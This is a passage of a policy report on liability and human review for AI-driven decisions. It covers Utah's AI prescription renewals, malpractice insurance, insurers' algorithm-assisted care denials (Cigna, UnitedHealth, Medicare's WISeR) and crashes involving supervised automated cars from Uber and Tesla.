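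The pilot's defenders can reply that human doctors also often renew prescriptions with little information. The state made this comparison in May 2026, when it considered requiring access to patients' health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Delay is also dangerous, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills may have a stroke while waiting for an appointment. The pilot should be compared with what would happen without it, including the refills patients would never get, but neither side has published that comparison.

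### What 500 clean reviews can show

Suppose doctors review Nolla's first 500 patients and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If that rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 500 cases, that is 0.6%. Any higher rate would produce at least one serious error in 500 cases more than 95% of the time.

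| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |

The true rate may be far lower. A wrong acne cream seldom does lasting harm, so 500 clean reviews may be enough for Nolla. But Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and a serious error rate of 0.24% would be alarming for a drug like that.

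The rule also assumes that the doctors catch every serious error. If they catch only half, 500 clean reviews provide only as much evidence as 250 reviews that would catch every error, and the limit doubles to 1.2%. The rule further assumes that later patients resemble the first 500 and that the company does not change the system. Strictly, a company that installs a new model has to restart the count.

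The final stage is even less informative. Doctors have to review about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. If they sample 10%, the AI has to complete 30,000 renewals. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 in nine months, and at that pace 30,000 would take more than 37 years. Volume will presumably grow, but then more patients will have been exposed before anyone sees the problem. Sampling blood thinners and heart drugs much more heavily than vitamins would help.

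Pharmacists provide one more check. A quote in Drug Topics (2026), which covers another Utah renewal pilot by Legion Health, points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure and Doctronic's AI cannot. But a pharmacist who dispenses hundreds of prescriptions a day may well assume that the company has already checked them.

### Silent policies and new exclusions

Insurers have to decide who pays for the errors that remain. Most professional policies were written before anyone used AI at work and do not mention it, a problem Clyde & Co warn about as "silent AI". A doctor who relies on a faulty AI summary is probably covered, because the claim concerns the doctor's own negligence. A policy covering the "professional services" of licensed staff is less certain to pay for a renewal in which no licensed person took part. Coverage is therefore most uncertain in the third stage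 of the Utah pilots.

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, and Lloyd's of London eventually required its members to state in each policy whether it covered them. The same process has started for AI. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which pays when, for example, a customer is hurt on a firm's premises. Professional mistakes are usually covered by a separate policy, so the exclusions should have little direct effect on doctors and lawyers.

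The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion designed for policies that include professional liability. It removes coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A consulting firm with that clause would itself have to pay a claim over references invented by AI, which would give it a strong reason to check for them. But a small firm might be unable to pay, and then the client would bear the loss.

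Insurers have a sensible reason to be nervous about AI, because a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Doctors usually make their mistakes one at a time, so an insurer with thousands of doctors can predict its yearly losses quite well.

### Policies written for AI failures

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by Lloyd's underwriters in 2025. These policies cover claims caused by a tool performing worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. This rewards a developer for keeping its system up to standard. But a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, as expected, could harm many people without triggering such a policy.

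The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with safety requirements and outside audits. An audit lets an insurer reward precautions before anyone has made a claim. However, its value depends on the quality of its tests, and a company can prepare for those.

### When insurance rewards care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. Suppose a company's AI renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, and the company faces ten successful claims of $300,000 each as a result. Having doctors review every renewal would cost $1 million and halve the claims, saving $1.5 million in payouts.

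| Company's insurance | Company's saving from review | Worth the $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Company pays half of each claim | $750,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium cut by $1.5 million for review | $1.5 million | Yes |

A fully insured company therefore still has reason to be careful if its insurer can verify the review and prices it correctly. Going uninsured also encourages less care than the first row suggests. A start-up with $2 million in the bank cannot lose more than that, however many people it harms. Its insurer would have far more to lose, and so more reason to insist on precautions.

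Insurance premiums depend on the cost of claims, which can fall even when errors don't. Terms of service that cap damages and force patients into arbitration save an insurer money, as better software does, and are much cheaper to write. Utah bars Nolla from putting such limits in its terms, so any premium Nolla pays should better reflect the harm it causes.

The hard part of insuring AI prescribing is pricing the risk, because insurers have little evidence to go on. Kaplan (2026), in *The precipice of real AI-driven change in health care*, asks how malpractice premiums would change if AI improved medicine. American premiums depend mostly on a doctor's specialty and location, so a careful doctor often pays about as much as a careless one in the same field and area. Claims are also rare. At the rate Ben Strong gave for radiology, about one per 100,000 studies, an insurer would expect no claims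 from Doctronic's first 600 renewals, even if the system was mediocre.

With enough data, insurance can make medicine safer. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed claims and found many deaths and brain injuries that better monitoring of patients' breathing could have prevented. Monitoring became standard, some insurers charged less to anaesthetists who used it, and deaths and premiums fell, though better drugs and training also contributed. But those claims had built up over years when anaesthetists' methods changed little. A malpractice claim can take years to settle, and by then the company will probably have replaced the AI system that made the error.

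## Health insurers' use of AI to recommend denials of care

When a health insurer's software wrongly recommends denying payment for a treatment, the insurer keeps the money unless someone successfully challenges the decision. The reviewer who should catch the error is usually a clinician on the insurer's payroll. A malpractice insurer, by contrast, has a reason to want fewer errors because it loses money when an AI system it covers harms a patient.

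### How an insurer decides whether to pay

American health insurers pay for care only if the patient's plan covers it and they consider it medically necessary. They can decide before treatment (prior authorisation), while the patient is in a hospital or nursing home, or when the bill arrives. Software can help at each point, for example by comparing requests with written criteria, approving straightforward ones, or forecasting how long a patient will need care.

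Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons, according to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, who investigated the insurer Cigna for the news organisation ProPublica in 2023. The patient's own doctor has usually recommended the treatment, and two people with the same diagnosis may need different care. A denial therefore overrules that doctor, and lawmakers want another doctor to take responsibility for it.

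Insurers can usually let software approve a request without a clinician reviewing it. It makes sense to have looser rules for approvals than for denials, because an insurer pays when its software approves too much and so will want to fix the mistakes, while the patient bears the consequences of a wrong denial.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's rules do not cover. It is much simpler than today's AI systems, but it gave doctors the same job of confirming what the software had found. According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

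One Cigna doctor reportedly denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, this would have taken 20 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the month. A former Cigna doctor told reporters, "We literally click and submit", and said that 50 denials took ten seconds (Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

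A doctor who does not open the patient's file cannot catch an error that only the file would reveal. The doctors must therefore have caught almost none of these errors, even though every denial carried a doctor's name.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If PxDx only checks whether two codes appear together on a list, a doctor has little to add, and 1.2 seconds of review may be enough. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing either, and a patient who reads that a medical director has reviewed the claim will be misled.

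### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, which owns the largest American health insurer, is about whether software replaced doctors altogether. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital. Its nH Predict tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

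Gene Lokken broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022 and was having physical therapy that July when UnitedHealth stopped covering his care. Appeals on his behalf failed. He has since died, and his estate and other members are suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the AI tool nH Predict "in place of real medical professionals" and knew that it had a 90% error rate.

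Based on Healthcare Dive's account of the original lawsuit, the alleged 90% appears to be the share of appealed denials that were overturned. If so, it would be wrong to treat it as the tool's error rate across all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. According to the company, they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide each one on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It says the tool only helps staff and families plan for the patient's discharge.

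However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. The forecast could therefore affect denials even if no doctor sees it. If the forecast is too short, the patient may face a review sooner, and each review could end their coverage.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care. If an insurer had promised less, these claims against it might have been dismissed too.

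The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, gave the members much of what they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on what it designed nH Predict to do, how much it expected to save on care after a hospital stay, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. It must also show how it paid and evaluated the coordinators and doctors. It does not have to hand over the tool's source code or data. If coordinators had targets for matching the tool's forecast, the rule that only doctors could deny care would look much weaker.

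The order also cites an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced the two together, the increase could have come from either. The higher rate also does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

The court let UnitedHealth amend its defence in the latest known ruling, a *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September. The members say they overpaid for their insurance, and UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate defence, a rule that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The members had opposed this defence in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Three days after the ruling, in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended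 Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denied wrongdoing and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. The members suing may still win, but more than four years after Lokken's injury, UnitedHealth has paid no damages in the lawsuit.

### When few patients appeal

The members also allege that UnitedHealth kept using a flawed tool because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If patients appealed 0.2% of 1,000 denials and won 90% of those appeals, they would overturn about two denials, and about 998 would remain in place.

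PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021. That data covers plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, mostly to people under 65, so the figure probably does not describe Medicare Advantage members, who seem to appeal more often. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported, the chair of a congressional committee said that the company's Medicare Advantage members appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and that about 80% of those denials were overturned. The Hertel Report cites the former health executive Archelle Georgiou, whose estimate of the appeal rate falls between these two.

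| Source of the rates | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Overturned per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint (alleged) | 0.2% | 90% | 2 |
| Georgiou's estimate | 7% | two-thirds | 47 |
| Cigna Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 20% | 80% | 160 |

Most denials stand in every row. Many of them may be correct, but appeals alone don't show how many. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 are wrong and that each saves the insurer $5,000. At the alleged rates, about 298 wrong denials would stand, saving the insurer $1.49 million. If it paid doctors $100 a case to review all 1,000 properly, and they caught 80% of the errors, it would spend $100,000 on the review and another $1.2 million on the 240 treatments it would then have to cover. Unlike Deloitte, which could have saved money by checking its references, this insurer would lose money by reviewing its denials properly.

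Losing an appeal does not change that calculation much if the insurer only has to pay for the treatment it should have covered. Federal law on employer health plans generally limits patients to that remedy. If patients overturn only two of 300 wrong denials, each reversal would have to cost the insurer about 150 times the price of the treatment to cancel its gain from all 300. If they overturned 160, a little under twice the price would be enough. Making appeals easier may therefore discourage wrong denials as much as raising penalties would. People who have just left hospital are not in a good position to fight an insurer, and PBS describes most explanations for denials as vague.

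Insurers have other reasons to avoid wrong denials. Members can switch plans, employers can take their business elsewhere, and doctors complain. But a patient often chooses a plan while healthy and learns how it handles nursing home stays only after needing one.

### How Medicare pays its WISeR contractors

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial of prior authorisation, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial started with 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. In each state, one technology company uses AI to help review the requests. A doctor can skip prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

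The federal agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), pays these contractors according to what they deny. The formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) starts with the average Medicare spending on the service in that area. CMS then subtracts a discount for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, pays the contractor 25% of the rest, and adjusts that for quality. For a service that costs Medicare $4,000, with a discount of 10%, the payment works out as follows:

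$4,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 = $900

| What happens | Contractor receives |
|---|---|
| It approves the request | $0 |
| It denies the request, the denial stands, and its quality score is high | $900 |
| It denies the request, the denial stands, and its quality score is in the lowest band | $810 |
| It denies the request, but a resubmission or appeal succeeds | $0 |

A contractor that loses an appeal forfeits its fee but pays no fine, so it ends up with the same payment as if it had approved the request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the scheme still discourages wrong denials because doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor has to pay for each new review while earning at most one fee. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a contractor. The argument about resubmissions is reasonable when the doctor is likely to contest a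 denial, but it is weaker when the doctor gives up after the first refusal, because the contractor then earns as much from a wrong denial as from a correct one.

A licensed clinician or clinical reviewer must confirm every denial. The guide does not specify how long the review should take or what the reviewer should see before the AI's recommendation. The law firm Reed Smith noted that CMS officials did not clarify the nature and extent of the review at a question session in July 2025.

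### The first year of WISeR

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records and has published about 1,000 pages of them. Two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. CMS told Virtix in March that its "denial patterns" raised questions, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

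In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on the first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If so, physician review led to approval of more than half of the requests that were not approved at first. Cohere and Virtix work under the same payment formula, so the formula alone cannot explain how often a contractor denies requests. The mix of requests may differ between the two states, and neither figure shows how many of the final denials were correct.

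Many of the early problems were delays. CMS warned four of the six contractors between January and March. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Arizona's had sent no letters at all. It blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said the clinical reviews were unaffected. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hanson points out that the warning letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

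The contractors answer to CMS, which answers to Congress. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice launching WISeR should have gone to lawmakers before it took effect (reprinted in the Congressional Record, 2026). According to Hanson, the office found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The law temporarily funding the programme expires on 11 December 2026. A House committee has approved a ban on spending money on the programme, but that bill stalled.

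### The case for automated review

Insurers argue that some requests for care have to be denied. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that Medicare covers a nursing facility only for people who need skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A patient who could recover at home gains little from staying in a facility, and other members or taxpayers pay for the stay. Unnecessary procedures also carry medical risks. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending.

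Faster approvals and less paperwork are compatible with careful denials. Software can speed up approvals by recognising complete, ordinary requests in seconds, which would leave clinicians more time for difficult ones. WISeR is also introducing exemptions for doctors who have submitted at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved, so that reliable doctors can avoid most of the paperwork.

The savings may be smaller than supporters hope, at least at first. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the health policy research group KFF agrees that prior authorisation can reduce wasteful care, but expects a modest effect in the first year. Most spending on WISeR services goes to skin substitutes for wounds. Rising prices have driven much of the growth in that spending, and prior authorisation does not lower prices.

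### What a signature rule can change

Several states have passed laws to keep a person in charge of denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in these reviews but bars the AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can do that, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. The AI must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about a group.

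Requiring a signature on its own would achieve little. Cigna's doctors were already signing the denials that reportedly took 1.2 seconds. SB 1120 is better than that because it specifies what the reviewer has to consider. A doctor who denied care as medically unnecessary without opening the file would now clearly be breaking the law. (An insurer might still say, as Cigna did, that its software was only checking codes.)

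But the law sets no minimum time for a review and does not change the insurer's financial incentives. A doctor who decides 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which may be enough for a back injection but far too little for a long nursing home stay. The doctor may also see the software's recommendation first and look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Distinguishing genuine human review from a formality is also a problem in European law. Having doctors record an opinion before they see the recommendation, as vRad's radiologists do, would help here too, provided the insurer did not penalise them for disagreeing.

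State laws also do not cover many patients. They generally cannot regulate employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, as happened in the Lokken case. WISeR is a federal programme, so California's SB 1120 would not apply to it even if California were one of the six states in the programme.

Regulators could check whether the reviews are genuine without waiting for patients to appeal. Insurers' internal records can show how long doctors spend on each case, which is how reporters learned about the 1.2 seconds. A regulator could also have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed. If they judged 80 out of 400 to be wrong, the regulator could estimate that about 20% of all unappealed denials were wrong and base a fine on that estimate, so that the insurer pays for errors even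 when patients don't notice them.

CMS could remove the incentive in WISeR more directly by paying the companies for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide, as it does with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims. The companies would then earn nothing extra from a wrong denial.

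## Drivers who supervise automated cars

The driver who supervises an automated car is the reviewer, and the developer is the company that builds the car or its software. The driver may have only a few seconds to notice and correct an error, while a doctor reviewing an insurance claim can open the patient's file and take as long as the employer allows. An error may kill a bystander who never agreed to rely on either the driver or the developer.

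### Why supervising a car is hard

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

The better such a system gets, the less the driver has to do. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 2,000 miles. Someone who drives it 40 miles a day will watch for 50 days, on average, before it makes one. If the developer makes these mistakes ten times rarer, the average becomes 500 days, and a driver who stops watching can cancel out the improvement.

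People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Ordinary driving is easier to concentrate on because the driver has to keep steering, and a driver who stops paying attention is quickly alerted when the car drifts out of its lane. Drivers lose that warning when the car keeps itself in its lane.

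### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was its only occupant. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

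| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The system first detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, and a built-in delay began |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

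The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The company had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking for false alarms, and it kept the Volvo's own emergency braking off whenever its software was driving. Uber relied on the driver to deal with emergencies, but the car did not alert her until it was too late.

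Vasquez's phone was streaming a television talent show, and the NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

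The NTSB also listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people supervising each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The state of Arizona also did little to oversee Uber's tests.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

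### Whether Vasquez was in a moral crumple zone

Elish's moral crumple zone, in which someone takes the blame for a system they had little power to control, only partly fits Vasquez. She was looking at a phone, and she could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road, as Uber paid her to do, so it is fair to blame her. A driver who watched the road and still had no time to react would be a much better example.

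But Uber controlled much that Vasquez did not, including the delay, the disabled brakes and the empty seat beside her. It should have expected some people who spent hours alone in these cars to look at their phones, and it had a camera that could have caught them. Her guilt does not make these decisions more reasonable. The NTSB spread responsibility across the driver, the company and the state, but the criminal courts punished only the driver, and in that narrower sense she did protect Uber from blame.

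Punishing Vasquez probably did little to prevent another such crash. By the time she pleaded guilty, Uber had sold its self-driving division. Uber made more useful changes in the months after Herzberg's death, while its road tests were suspended. Before resuming them, it put a second person back in each car, monitored its drivers more closely and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber had to convince officials and the public that its cars were safe, which was probably a stronger motive for these changes than what might happen to Vasquez.

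### The crash behind Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, who was a trained employee, George McGee was an ordinary customer driving home in his own Tesla Model S on 25 April 2019. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened and what the two sides still disputed.

McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, where it limited the car to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Just over a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign at the end of the road. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and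 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, but testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes.

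Tesla had evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention in the three months he had owned it, including one earlier on the day of the crash. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a country road with a stop sign.

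### How the jury divided the fault

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers of its limits. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom let both claims go to trial. She wrote that McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible.

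In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm to Benavides's parents at $59 million and the harm to Angulo at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed its share of each amount.

| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

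The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share, but the jury could not order him to pay it because he was not on trial. The victims received from him only whatever he had agreed to pay in the settlement.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, and Tesla alone must pay them. Bloom had allowed the jury to consider them because jurors could reasonably find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life", according to Fortune (2025). Punitive damages make up 82% of the $242.57 million total, so the division of fault affects what Tesla owes much less than one might expect from its 33% share.

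If McGee had been the one hurt, he would have collected nothing in most states. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that those states don't let a driver who was 67% at fault collect damages. It adds that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers using it. Tesla might owe a bystander millions and the driver nothing, even with the same flaws and the same division of fault. Lawsuits therefore give Tesla less reason to protect its customers than to protect the people they might hit.

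### The appeal

Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), America's largest business lobby, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

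In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding, looking away and overriding the cruise control. The plaintiffs' own experts had conceded that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

One of those experts, Mary Cummings, thought that McGee reached for the phone because he trusted the car to cope. She had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses drivers, though a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Her argument about the strikeouts was stronger. Tesla changed Autopilot in a later recall, and she said that under the new rules McGee would probably have been suspended from using it that day. He would then have had to steer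 for himself and might have left the phone on the floor.

Tesla also argues that the car was not defective, because no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs say it should have had a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is not a party to the case, replies in its amicus brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that the extra braking could have made cars stop for imaginary hazards and be hit from behind.

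That is a reasonable objection to the extra braking, but it is weaker against the other two features. General Motors was already selling a Cadillac whose Super Cruise system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. One model does not establish an industry standard, but it shows that a carmaker could have included both features.

Tesla and its supporters warn that companies will add less safety technology if courts punish them for adding it. This concern is serious because driver assistance that prevents many crashes will still be involved in some. But the camera and the limit on location would have restrained Autopilot, so a carmaker worried about liability has a good reason to add them. Blaming drivers is also an old defence. Kroll and colleagues recall that the car industry used to attribute crashes to individual recklessness, until Ralph Nader argued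 in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that responsibility was shared much more widely.

The case against the punitive damages is stronger. Florida law reserves them for extreme misconduct. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues in its amicus brief that Tesla followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less at fault than McGee. The brief relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

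The plaintiffs can point to the warnings Tesla had received. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB advised six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict automation to the conditions it was designed for and to monitor drivers better. Tesla did not reply, and it says that the federal car-safety regulator later rejected that advice. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. The company had denied to the other side that certain data from the crash existed, but an outside researcher later managed to retrieve it.

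Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation says the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share.

| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million |
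| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Tesla is not liable | Nothing |

Tesla will have saved money by refusing the $60 million offer only if the court removes almost all of the punitive damages, cuts the compensation as well, or overturns the verdict.

### Later settlements

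Tesla has since settled at least two similar lawsuits. One concerned Johna Story, 71, who had stepped out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around an earlier crash. A Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system, which also requires supervision, hit and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver. Sun glare had caused the earlier crash, and regulators are investigating whether the system fails to detect when glare, dust or fog is blinding its cameras. The same glare may also dazzle the driver, who is then less able to correct the system's errors.

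The other case involved Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck that was blocking the road with its lights flashing. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The car's data reportedly showed that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*. A driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road, so a system that checks only for a hand on the wheel can miss inattention. Tesla settled less than two months before the trial was due to start on 26 October 2026.

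Tesla also settled cases before the Benavides verdict, so these two settlements do not prove that the verdict changed its approach. Even so, the jury awarded four times what Tesla could have settled for, which gives the company more reason to avoid another trial. Settlements spare families years of litigation, but other carmakers can learn little from these two because nobody disclosed the terms and no jury decided how much of the fault was Tesla's.

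### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

A Florida jury decided six years after the crash how much of the driving had been Tesla's responsibility. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle that question before a car goes on the road. Ministers can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still be fit to drive, keep the car insured and take over when the system signals them to.

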